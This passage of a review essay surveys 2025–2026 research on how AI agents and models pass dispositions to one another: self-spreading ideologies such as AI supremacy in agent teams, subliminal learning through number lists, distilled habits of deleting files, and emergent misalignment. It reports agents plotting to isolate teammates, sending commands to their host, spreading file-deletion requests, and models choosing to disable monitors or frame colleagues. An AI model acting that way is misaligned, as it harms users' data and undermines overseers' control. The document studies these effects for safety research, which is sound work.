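Content can also matter more when ideas compete for space. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, the texts contained arguments about housing or about a controversial speaker on campus. When strong and weak arguments shared a text, 25% of the main ideas in the strong ones survived, compared with 14% in the weak ones. When each argument was passed on alone, the strong ones led by only four percentage points on housing and trailed by two on the speaker. Most of the model's preference for strong arguments therefore depended on competition. Cook and Mineka's monkeys were selective without it, since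 they did not learn to fear flowers even when their tapes showed no snakes.

### Ideologies in a team of agents

A model can retell an anxious post without becoming anxious. To find out whether agents take up an idea as their own, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. They did this in a team of agents writing software and in a chain of agents that met in pairs.

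Each team had six agents. Five of them began with coding tasks and could write files, run programs and message one another. The researchers gave the sixth an ideology to spread, and it could do nothing except send messages. They tested four ideologies:

- AI welfare: people should take the possible consciousness and interests of AI systems seriously.
- Whale welfare: whales deserve protection.
- Country supremacy: one country should dominate the world. This had separate versions for China, the United States and Germany.
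- AI supremacy: AI systems should be free of human control and dominate people.

The researchers classed the first two as benign and the others as harmful.

Each of the five coding agents kept a private memory file. After 30 turns, the researchers told the agents that their context was about to be wiped and gave them one more turn to write down what was important to them. A language model then scored each file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as having adopted the ideology only if its file scored 3, meaning the file clearly advocated the ideology. The researchers had also tried judging the agents' conversations and questioning the agents afterwards, but these methods gave noisier results.

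Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash could adopt the idea of AI supremacy, while those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. The idea of AI welfare spread among agents on all of these models except DeepSeek, whose agents did not write it to memory. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of ability, so a low score does not always mean that an agent rejected the idea.

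The results for Haiku look the most like selective learning. In one run, a team of Haiku agents stopped working on their assigned programs and began planning software to translate whale calls. Haiku took up neither of the harmful ideologies, while Gemini took up both kinds of content.

Writing in favour of an ideology did not usually lead to serious harm. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy often wrote files to preserve or spread it, and some discussed how to isolate teammates that had not joined. Agents in only one of 20 runs went as far as sending commands to the cloud service that hosted them. A note in a memory file is therefore only weak evidence of a new disposition.

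### How the message changed along the way

In the chain experiments, two agents could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then wiped both agents' contexts but kept the files of any agent that had taken up the message. That agent then met a new one, with its files as its only record of the earlier conversation. Some chains ran for ten meetings.

Ideologies could survive all ten meetings when the messages carrying them were ones the researchers had developed for this setting. But many messages that had looked successful over two meetings changed during longer chains. Agents usually passed on an idea in their own words, and its meaning shifted towards something they found more acceptable. In one chain, an early message said that humans should choose the goals but that AI systems were superior at deciding how to reach them. By a late meeting, little of this remained except an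 idle agent keeping its instructions in place until humans gave it a goal. A message about American dominance became one about how much agents depend on their hardware and operating system.

The idea of AI welfare also changed. In one chain, the argument for AI rights disappeared, leaving only a custom of treating each new agent as though it had a mind worth taking seriously. A benign idea could therefore lose its content, as a harmful one could. This happened partly because the agents often blended the new idea with a file of standing instructions that each had from the start, which told them to be helpful, among other things.

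The altered messages kept spreading about as well as the originals. Someone who counted only how many agents passed a message on would have concluded that the ideology had spread, even in chains where little of it was left. Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided this mistake by also asking the agents questions that would reveal the belief. For instance, one agent defended China's superiority when asked to help a user argue against it.

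The researchers concluded that harmful ideas spread less well overall than benign ones, although they did spread in some models. Another study, from October 2026, also found that more harmful goals spread less.

An idea that most agents reject could still spread through a network with enough contact. If p is the chance that an adopter wins over the next agent it meets, an idea tends to spread when each adopter meets more than 1/p new agents. That is more than two new agents when p is 0.5, and more than ten when p is 0.1.

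### Not the same message with its object swapped

Cook and Mineka reused the same footage for both objects, but Papadopoulos and colleagues used a different message for each ideology. They had a language model revise each message over several rounds and kept the versions that spread best. Any comparison between two ideologies therefore also compares two pieces of writing.

They also developed the messages on different models. In the chain study, they used Haiku for the benign ideologies and Gemini for the harmful ones. In the team study, they used both models for the benign ideologies but only Gemini for the harmful ones. Haiku might respond better to messages developed on Haiku, whatever those messages were about.

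But the researchers made this choice because they had first tried to develop harmful messages for the teams on Haiku, and every attempt failed. Those failures are better evidence than the adoption rates that content matters, because the model and the procedure were the same and the goal was different. This is still not a controlled comparison, because the procedure produced new wording each time and the researchers say they made little effort to find its best settings.

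The three versions of country supremacy, all tested on Gemini, show how much the particular message can matter. They make the same kind of claim about different countries. When the researchers reused the messages from the team study in the chain, the German one did not persuade even the first agent, while the Chinese and American ones lasted for ten meetings. This difference is as large as any between harmful and benign ideas, and it seems more likely to come from the wording than from a special resistance in Gemini to German dominance.

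In the same test, the message about whales rarely lasted more than a few meetings, so two harmful ideologies outlasted a benign one. The whale message was tested on Haiku and the others on Gemini, so the choice of model could explain the difference. Even the longest-lasting messages left the agents with only a weak version of the ideology.

The researchers also had a model rewrite messages in a different style while keeping the ideology. This often changed how well the messages spread, sometimes helping and sometimes hurting. *From Storytelling to Facebook* kept style from affecting the comparison by changing only one detail in each story. In chains of three, 1,080 people passed on short stories. Half the chains received a version with a disgusting, threatening or negative detail, and half received a version with that detail changed. An equivalent test for agents would change only the belief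 in a message.

### Harm that agents did not recognise

Haiku's resistance to harmful ideologies did not extend to harmful actions. The researchers wrote four more messages, each asking an agent to do something and pass the request on. The requests ranged from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files, and all four spread in both Haiku and Gemini. A fifth, which asked agents to give away secrets, failed completely with Haiku but had some success with Gemini.

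The agents seem to have accepted the harmful requests because they thought the actions were useful. If so, an agent's response depends on whether it recognises the harm. An openly stated belief that AI should rule over people is easy to recognise as harmful, while deleting files can look like tidying up. A fair comparison would need two messages whose harm is equally obvious and equally serious.

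GPT-5.4 did not adopt AI supremacy in the teams but was about as likely as Haiku to accept the action messages. Sonnet resisted all of them. It even rejected harmless requests, because it treated any instruction to pass the message on as a warning sign. Yet Sonnet had adopted AI welfare in the teams. It apparently objected to how the harmless requests spread, largely regardless of their content.

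In all these experiments, the sender openly tried to persuade the other agent, whereas a frightened monkey makes no argument. An agent that refuses a request may still have understood it. Some agents that refused described the request in detail and listed the features that had made them suspicious. The monkeys in the flower group, by contrast, watched hours of fearful behavior and showed no sign of having connected it with flowers.

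Spread also depends on whether an adopter brings up the idea and whether the other agent accepts it. In one group of agents that had taken up an action message, adopters brought it up in about 31% of meetings, and the other agent accepted it in about 55% of those, for an overall success rate of 17%. Most of the failures happened because the adopter never mentioned the message, so they don't show how readily other agents would have learned it. Giving agents coding tasks also slowed the spread, mainly because adopters focused on the work and failed to pass the message on.

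The setting could stop posts from spreading, whatever their content. The researchers built a small copy of Moltbook, the social network for agents, and tried to develop posts that would spread there. No post, harmful or harmless, spread beyond the first agent by persuasion alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and other posts distracted them.

They found little sign of such spread on the real Moltbook either. After removing one large spam campaign, they searched about 700,000 posts and found roughly 2,000, by some 400 authors, that were meant to spread something from agent to agent. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted on a regular schedule wrote most of the posts. A few other agents complied, but activity stopped soon after the seven accounts stopped posting. Posts can evidently get agents to repeat a request without starting a self-sustaining chain.

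### A warning that worked on harmless ideas too

A short warning protected agents better than anything else the researchers tried. They added a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions saying that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. The action messages then stopped spreading. Some warned agents also persuaded the sender to remove the message from its own files.

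The researchers then tried to develop messages that would work despite the warning. They tested more than 150 on Haiku, and none spread beyond the first agent it reached, though they could not rule out that a more sophisticated message would succeed. They tested the warning only on requests for action, so its effect on the ideologies is unknown. An ideology need not contain a direct request, and an agent that had adopted one might pass it on just by talking about it.

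Unlike the monkeys that became immune by watching calm companions, these agents had received a rule about how an idea spreads. The rule applied equally to an advertisement, a deleted folder and a friendly custom, so its success shows that agents can be selective about the form of a message, but not whether they find some content harder to learn. A warning about one behaviour, like the warnings that reduced cheating in Vaid's teams, is closer to a limit on content, but someone has to supply it.

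### Learning rules that mean nothing

A model already has associations with ideologies from its training, so it is hard to tell what it learned from another agent. Two studies avoided this problem by using arbitrary rules. Gillian Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek of Johns Hopkins University worked on both, but the studies' methods differ considerably.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, placed a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café or a clothes shop, drawn as a grid. The newcomer had an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. There were six to ten agents in total, all subject to a rule that nobody had told the newcomer. There were 50 such rules. One might forbid a marked area, require people to queue in a zigzag, or reserve certain seats for people with a particular shirt colour. Agents could break a rule, but a red cross visible to everyone then appeared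 on any agent that did.

The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the rule by acting and watching. The researchers then tested the newcomer in new situations with no further chance to learn. An attempt succeeded only if the newcomer completed its errand without breaking the rule once. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so the main difficulty was learning the rule rather than following it.

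People reached 88%, but this figure uses only the best result for each rule, because the researchers wanted to confirm that the tasks were possible. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 rules, so about four people tried each rule, and the average person may have done considerably worse.

The models' beliefs about the rule improved most after they broke it themselves, less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all after another agent followed it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to stay at least a certain distance from members of other groups. It held this belief for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it without receiving a red cross. It changed its mind only after receiving a red cross itself.

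A good learner would show some of this pattern, because a red cross on your own move identifies a forbidden action, while seeing one more person walk normally across a café rules out very little. The models also had a lasting record of the violations they had seen but could look back at other events for only ten steps, which made it harder to learn from good behaviour. Neither point justifies the mistake in the example, since at about three contradictory moves per step, roughly 30 would have been in view at any time. These points also don't explain why the models learned less from another agent's red cross than from their own.

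The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on some of the rules and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

### Copying too much

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found that agents can pick up other agents' habits, although the results above might suggest that they rarely do. In a group discussion of difficult exam questions, two established agents shared their reasoning only with agents that followed a hidden rule. The 48 rules concerned how to write, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "because" with an invented word. If the newcomer broke the rule, the others gave it no useful reply, and it had to answer without their help.

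A newcomer that had only a record of recent discussions mostly failed to follow the rule, even when it ran on a strong Claude model. The researchers then added a second step, in which a language model edited the newcomer's draft to fit the group. In different versions of this step, the model had to match earlier messages, work out the rule first, compare accepted messages with rejected ones, or reason about what the other agents believed. All versions helped, though the results varied greatly with the rule and the model.

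Next, the researchers gave the established agents quirks that had nothing to do with the rule. For example, an agent might write everything in lower case when the rule was to include a smiley face. The researchers called the copying of these quirks over-imitation, the term psychologists use when children copy pointless actions. The better a model followed the rule, the more it copied the quirks. Drawing the model's attention to which messages the group had rejected reduced over-imitation but did not eliminate it.

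Many models copied quirks more often than they followed the rule, but this is less striking than it sounds because copying any one of several quirks counted as over-imitation, while there was only one rule to follow. If a model copied each of three quirks half the time, independently, it would copy at least one in 87.5% of its messages (1 − 0.5³). The written descriptions of the rules are clearer evidence. One correctly included the required symbol but also listed another symbol and two words that were only quirks.

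Children copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage, so Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and introduced quirks that used up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and rule-following both fell sharply for nearly all the models. The researchers concluded that the models had kept copying even though it left fewer words for the rest of the answer. The models that had copied most before had the largest drops, which supports this conclusion, but a strict word limit could lower performance by itself.

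Li and colleagues had also tested for copying but found a different result. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. But it could see a red cross whenever anyone broke the real rule, while Wynn and colleagues' newcomers received only an unhelpful reply. The model had also already shown that it could learn these rules, which made confusion less likely.

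The two studies' findings are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. In both, agents left to themselves learned little from watching others. The heavy copying appeared once a model had the job of making a message fit the group, which gave it some reason to copy everything it saw. Agents can therefore pick up meaningless habits from one another, at least when something directs them to, but they are poor at working out which habits matter.

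This result is useful because the experiments on cheating had not tested whether agents copy harmless habits. But both studies used only arbitrary rules, and neither included a rule or quirk that an agent might object to. Cook and Mineka's monkey experiments would have had the same gap if they had used only flowers and rabbits.

Wynn and colleagues' discussion group would be a convenient setting for testing whether content decides what spreads. One established agent could end every message with a meaningless symbol, and another could cite a source that does not exist. If both habits appeared equally often and equally visibly, and the newcomer took up only the symbol, the difference would be hard to explain by the sender's persuasiveness or by a general failure to learn from others. The researchers would still need to swap the habits between the agents and use several examples of each kind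 before attributing the difference to content.

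## What a model picks up when trained on another model's outputs

The quirks that Wynn and colleagues' agents copied were visible in the messages, but training can also pass on traits that no reader would find in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. The researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on the lists came to prefer owls too.

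The agents that rejected the AI supremacy message could read it, but a student model trained on numbers has no such message to recognise. If some traits still fail to transfer to the student, the reason can't simply be that it rejected a message it had read.

### Number lists that carry a preference

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models. Their procedure had five steps:

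1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves an animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 examples.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on these examples, without the prompt about the animal.
5. They ask this student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count the answers that name the animal.

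Before training, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in up to 50.4%. When the system prompt in both training and testing called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

The preference depended heavily on the system prompt, so it was narrower than a general disposition. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with Qwen's usual system prompt did so in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Students trained with the ChatGPT prompt hardly ever named wolves with Qwen's.

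The training method also mattered. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank limits how complex the add-on can be. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. That is probably too general, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

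Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal lies in how often a biased teacher uses each number. They built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in a family of small models called Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers sharply weakened the effect in larger models, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others.

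### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student began as the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an intuitive reason. A preference for owls changes the numbers the teacher generates in a way that depends on arbitrary details of its weights. A student can pick up the preference from those numbers only if its own weights share those details.

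Suppose training the teacher changed its weights by d, a list with one entry for each weight. Let J be the matrix of each output's sensitivity to a small change in each weight. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about Jd.

The student starts as a copy of the original model and learns to match the teacher's outputs. Once the student's weights have changed by s, half the squared error between the two is about:

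½‖Js − Jd‖²

Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces this error fastest. At the start s is zero, and that direction is JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. If the positive number a sets the size of the step, the student's first step is:

s = aJᵀJd

To compare this step with the teacher's change, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

d · s = a(Jd) · (Jd) = a‖Jd‖²

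A square is never negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and d = (0.3, −0.1). Jd is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the student's step is (0.1a, 0.2a). The dot product of this step with d is 0.03a − 0.02a = 0.01a, which matches the formula's value of a times 0.1². The student has not copied the teacher weight by weight, though, because its second weight went up while the teacher's went down. If d were (0.2, −0.1), Jd would be zero and the student would learn nothing.

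Suppose the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step that reduced some error, such as failing to name owls. Any small step by the student that has a positive inner product with the teacher's step then reduces that error too. Training the student to match the teacher's numbers can therefore also make it prefer owls.

If the student starts from a different model, the formula no longer contains a square. Suppose the student's sensitivities are (−1, 2) and its output begins at the same value as the original model's. Matching the teacher's output now moves the student's weights by (−0.1a, 0.2a), and the product with d is −0.05a. The student's output still gets closer to the teacher's, but its weights move against d.

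*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for a small network that reads handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that play no part in reading them. A student trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise, became much better than chance at reading digits, but only when the two networks had the same starting weights.

The derivation covers one training step, and real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't guarantee that the student's later steps will keep moving it toward the teacher's trait. Language models also train on sampled words or numbers, usually with a different measure of error than the derivation uses.

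The result doesn't depend on what the trait is, so d could stand for a love of owls or a habit of lying. The theory allows some traits to pass more easily than others, depending on the trace Jd that each leaves in the outputs, but it gives no reason to expect harmful traits to leave a fainter trace than harmless ones.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters, using Pythia models that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did and, among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming it.

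| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point therefore helps a lot but is not required. The strongest results between different models often came after so much training that the student had become worse at language in general.

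Sharing a starting point with the teacher no longer gave the student a consistent advantage when the student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. This method gives the student more information, because the probabilities cover animal names even when the text contains none. When Tang and colleagues left those names out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply.

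### Which preferences get through

A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model can pick up the teacher's preference for some animals but not others. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict which. They averaged the difference between a model's internal activity with and without an instruction to love an animal. Adding this average to the internal activity of an ordinary copy of the model, a technique called steering, often made the copy favour the animal. In Qwen, steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not pick up a preference for any of these animals from a teacher's numbers.

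Across the 16 animals tested, the student model learned more when steering worked better. Peacocks were an exception at first, because steering worked but the student learned nothing after two passes through the data. The student did learn when training was extended to ten passes.

These failures look a little like the monkeys' failure to learn about flowers, because the procedure was the same and only the preferred animal changed. But Blank and colleagues attribute them to how strongly the model represents each preference, so they need not reflect a general resistance to a kind of content. The rank used in training could also be responsible. Blank and colleagues trained their students at rank 8. Nief and colleagues found only a weak effect for eagles at that rank, but a strong one at rank 64. A researcher who tried only rank 8 might wrongly conclude that a student could not learn to prefer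 eagles.

The student also picks up a less precise preference than the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher a favourite from a list of 30 items, such as colours or cities, and measured how training changed the student's preference for all 30. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other item gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 of those an item from the same group did, such as a colour of similar hue. They measured relative gains, which can be large for an answer that remains rare, but they report that the pattern also held for the final probabilities.

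Students may not acquire a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the teachers in these studies always like the thing being tested. A student that names owls as its favourite animal may have learned to favour them, or training may only have made it more likely to bring up owls. Using a teacher that hates owls would help to distinguish these explanations. If its students also named owls as their favourite, they would have picked up the topic but not the teacher's attitude towards it.

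### Safe transcripts and destructive habits

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested the transfer of a harmful habit, rather than a harmless preference such as a fondness for wolves. The training data were transcripts of agents at work, which developers do use, rather than number lists, which are unusual training data.

The researchers trained a teacher model on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete a file, close an account or take another irreversible action. The teacher then planned 400 harmless jobs, such as writing a report. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word related to deletion, including "clean" and "drop", and trained a student model on the rest. They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something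 or choose a milder action such as archiving.

They also trained two kinds of control student. One learned from a teacher trained on random tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. The table shows how often each model's first real action was destructive, both when it wrote a single plan and when it could look around first and its actions took effect in a simulated system.

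| Model | Single plan | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Student of destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% |

In the single-plan test, even a control student, trained on the plans of a teacher with no destructive habit, could become more destructive. Dang and colleagues suggest that the short plans taught students to commit immediately to an action, which was sometimes destructive. When agents could investigate first, both controls stayed close to the original model, while the destructive teacher's student did not.

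The size of the effect is uncertain, because three training runs with different random seeds gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the single-plan test. The habit also passed from a Llama teacher to three Qwen students, whose average rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three became less destructive than the original model.

It is not clear how the student picked up the habit. The visible actions in the filtered plans were, if anything, milder than those in the reversible-action teacher's plans, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious. The filter itself may have passed on the habit, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', which left an unusual selection of jobs. An AI reviewer removed one plan out of 1,200, but it checked each plan separately and so would have missed this pattern. However,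 the habit also passed in larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans, so the selection may not be the explanation.

Dang and colleagues also tested a teacher that favored reversible actions. Its students chose a reversible action in 82.7% of tasks where deletion was the correct response, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The filter had not removed reversible actions, so the students could imitate them directly, and the result can't show that good habits pass more easily than bad ones. Another teacher learned to take destructive actions mainly when a certain phrase appeared, and its students did not pick up the habit. The habit was also weaker in that teacher to begin with, which may be why it did not pass on, rather than its dependence on the phrase.

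Students had become destructive by default, but they nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

### Insecure code and what it implies

In subliminal learning, the student acquires a trait that its training data does not show. In emergent misalignment, the model learns a narrow behavior that the data does show, along with much broader misbehavior. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and no warning. The resulting models sometimes endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics or misogyny in conversations unrelated to programming. *Nature* published a version of this work in January 2026.

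Two controls help to explain the result. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. Models trained on insecure code also did not become misaligned in this way when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In those examples, supplying the code helped the user rather than secretly betraying them.

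This second comparison resembles the spliced tapes, since the demonstrated behaviour stays the same while its setting changes. It suggests that the intention implied by the code matters more than the code itself. But the model could instead have learned something narrower from the mention of a class, which is to write insecure code when someone asks for it for teaching. It would then have learned when to act badly without judging anyone's intentions.

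The task a model performs for the user also affects how far misalignment spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one combination of topic (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advising, tutoring, criticising or summarising), then tested them on all twelve combinations. Misalignment spread readily to a new topic but less readily to a new task. For example, a model trained to tutor badly about medicine was likely to tutor badly about sports, but less likely to write a harmful summary.

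Some of this difference may arise because some questions leave more room for harmful answers than others. A question about a risky investment leaves room for a plausible harmful answer, while a request to summarise a page of mathematics leaves very little. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each question left, and questions with more room produced more misaligned answers. However, this does not explain all of the difference, because they found the same pattern with an artificial language in which every task had exactly one "aligned" and one "misaligned" answer.

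### Harmless tastes and a misaligned model

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes what is probably the closest equivalent to the flower condition in the monkey experiments. One of its training sets contained only unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, such as unusual tastes in art. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on this set still raised the model's average misalignment score from 0.03 to 0.49.

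The score averages four tests, each on a scale from zero to one. Two measure false answers to factual questions and harmful answers to open-ended ones. The other two describe situations in which the model could disable a system that monitors it, or frame a colleague to gain more power. The model had no tools in these situations, so these two tests measure only what it wrote.

In the monkey experiments, observers failed to learn to fear the harmless object, a flower. Here, training on harmless content led to harmful conduct, so emergent misalignment does not require obvious harm in the training data. But the outcomes differ. The closest equivalent of learning to fear the flower would be learning the odd taste, which GPT-4.1 did easily, and it also became misaligned.

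One explanation is that the model infers a character from its examples. Someone who keeps stating tastes that most people reject may seem likely to reject other norms as well. Training a model in the same way on popular tastes would help test whether any strong opinions about art have the same effect.

Tagade and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that fine-tuning disrupts the model's existing character rather than installing a coherent bad one. They asked models "Who are you?" 100 times. After most kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning on the unpopular tastes, the models gave many different identities, often naming the wrong developer. In Qwen and another open model, fine-tuning meant to confuse the model about which texts it had written also worsened misalignment, whether the misalignment already existed or was introduced later.

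The GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code fits this account less well, because it still usually identified itself correctly. The researchers point out that it had become no better than chance at recognising its own writing, and that it gave inconsistent answers about its identity when told to answer in the form of Python code. A disturbed identity may contribute to misalignment, but it is hard to call this the cause when the disturbance appears only in some tests.

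### Changing the lesson with a prompt

If misalignment depends on what an example implies about the assistant, changing the implication should change the result. Inoculation prompting uses this idea. Developers fine-tune the model with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove the instruction. The examples then show an assistant doing as it was told, which should make the model less likely to behave that way by default.

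Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the unpopular tastes under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then tested it without the instruction. This reduced misalignment. Leaving out the instruction and mixing in the original model's answers to questions about itself, at up to one third of the training data, reduced it further. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the second method added examples, increasing their number by 50%.

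The combination of both methods worked best. The model still learned the unpopular tastes, with very little misalignment, so the two can be separated.

Inoculation has the same ambiguity as the request for teaching. A model trained under an instruction to be evil may have learned to misbehave when it sees such an instruction. Some misalignment returned under system prompts that resembled the original one, although mixing in the self-descriptions reduced it. The method therefore differs from the immunisation of monkeys, which watched calm demonstrators before they saw any fear. Inoculation prompting shows the model the bad examples and is meant to limit when the model imitates them.

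### Misaligned models as teachers

Tagade and colleagues also collected self-descriptions from the GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on unpopular tastes. They fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 on these self-descriptions alone. On average, the new model was slightly more misaligned than the one that wrote them. Its answers to ordinary questions were less misaligned, but it did worse on the tests about monitoring and framing a colleague. Training on self-descriptions from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect.

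So misalignment passed through two rounds of training without any examples of insecure code or dangerous advice. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, but the answers had more meaningful content than a list of numbers. They addressed topics such as consciousness, and a misaligned model may describe itself in ways that openly suggest a strange character. The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of training data.

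Askin and colleagues used more ordinary text and a stricter filter. They misaligned a Llama teacher on one combination of topic and task, had it answer a broad range of harmless questions, and removed any answer that another model judged misaligned. On the test questions, an average of 83.3% of the teachers' answers were misaligned, compared with 6.7% of the student's answers before training. Students trained on the filtered answers reached 57.6%. Students trained on answers to mathematics problems reached only 25.6%, although they had six times as many examples.

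They then separated the teacher from the text by having students read responses written by one model while learning to match another model's probabilities for each next word. This makes the experiment more useful for studying selectivity. In Qwen, when the teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring, students gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time if the teacher had written the text, and 51.7% if a model misaligned on sports summaries had written it. When the teacher was misaligned on sports summaries, the rates were 16.4% with its own text and 12.8% with the other model's.

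Changing the teacher made a large difference, while changing the author of the text made little. The researchers concluded that the teacher determines where misalignment appears and the data determine how much of it reaches the student. This limit on learning comes from the teacher's probabilities and the choice of questions, and does not show that students resist one kind of misconduct more than another.

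There was one sign that good conduct transfers more fully than bad. Students took up only part of a misaligned teacher's behaviour, but a well-behaved teacher restored misaligned students almost completely. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training made them easier to restore. The comparison also favours the good teacher, because the researchers had filtered the bad teacher's answers but not the good teacher's.

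### Hidden signals without training

In all of these experiments the student's weights changed. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent can pick up a hidden preference just by reading. Earlier work had found that telling a model to love a particular number can make it favour a particular animal. Telling Qwen to love 613, for example, can make it favour lions.

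The researchers tested all 1,000 three-digit numbers and, for each animal, chose the ten that most increased the model's preference for it. They told the first agent in a chain of six to favour one of these numbers and to spread its enthusiasm. It wrote to the second agent, the second wrote to the third, and so on. The researchers then asked each agent for its favourite animal, with the messages it had sent or received still in its context. They excluded conversations that mentioned the animal, which made up fewer than 1% of the total.

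After conversations about the chosen numbers, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as a model that had read nothing. But talking about any number made lions a more common answer. Compared with random numbers, the chosen numbers increased the rate about 20-fold for the first agent, sixfold for the second and twofold for the last. At the last agent, the effect was still statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

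These agents discussed the number openly, so only its connection with the animal was hidden. That hidden connection still makes this case different from the open persuasion that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied. All six agents ran on the same model. An agent on a different model might take up the number without the animal, since the connection varies between models.

The effect on honesty was much smaller. In chains of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that had made the model more accurate on questions about common misconceptions with numbers that had made it less accurate. The average difference in accuracy was one percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third. The conversation itself reduced accuracy more. The model answered 78.7% of the questions correctly under an ordinary system prompt, but the third agent averaged about 74%, even with the numbers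 chosen to make it more truthful. This experiment gives little evidence that reading can pass on a disposition to deceive, although it can pass on a hidden preference for an animal.

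## Where a language model's selectivity could come from

One disposition can spread between models more easily than another even when the demonstrations of both are equally frequent and equally clear. There are at least three ways this can happen:

- Starting probability: the observer was already more likely to show one disposition before it saw any demonstration.
- Weight: each demonstration of one disposition changes the observer more than a demonstration of the other.
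- A bar on acting: the observer learns both dispositions but acts on only one.

An experiment that only counts how many observers copy the demonstrator can't distinguish between possible sources of selectivity, such as unequal starting probabilities and a bar on acting. The difference matters because unequal starting probabilities require no special learning, whereas a bar on acting leaves a disposition that could appear in behavior later.

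### The same evidence from different starting points

Suppose an observer follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If each demonstration multiplies the odds of a disposition by r, then after n demonstrations:

odds after = odds before × rⁿ

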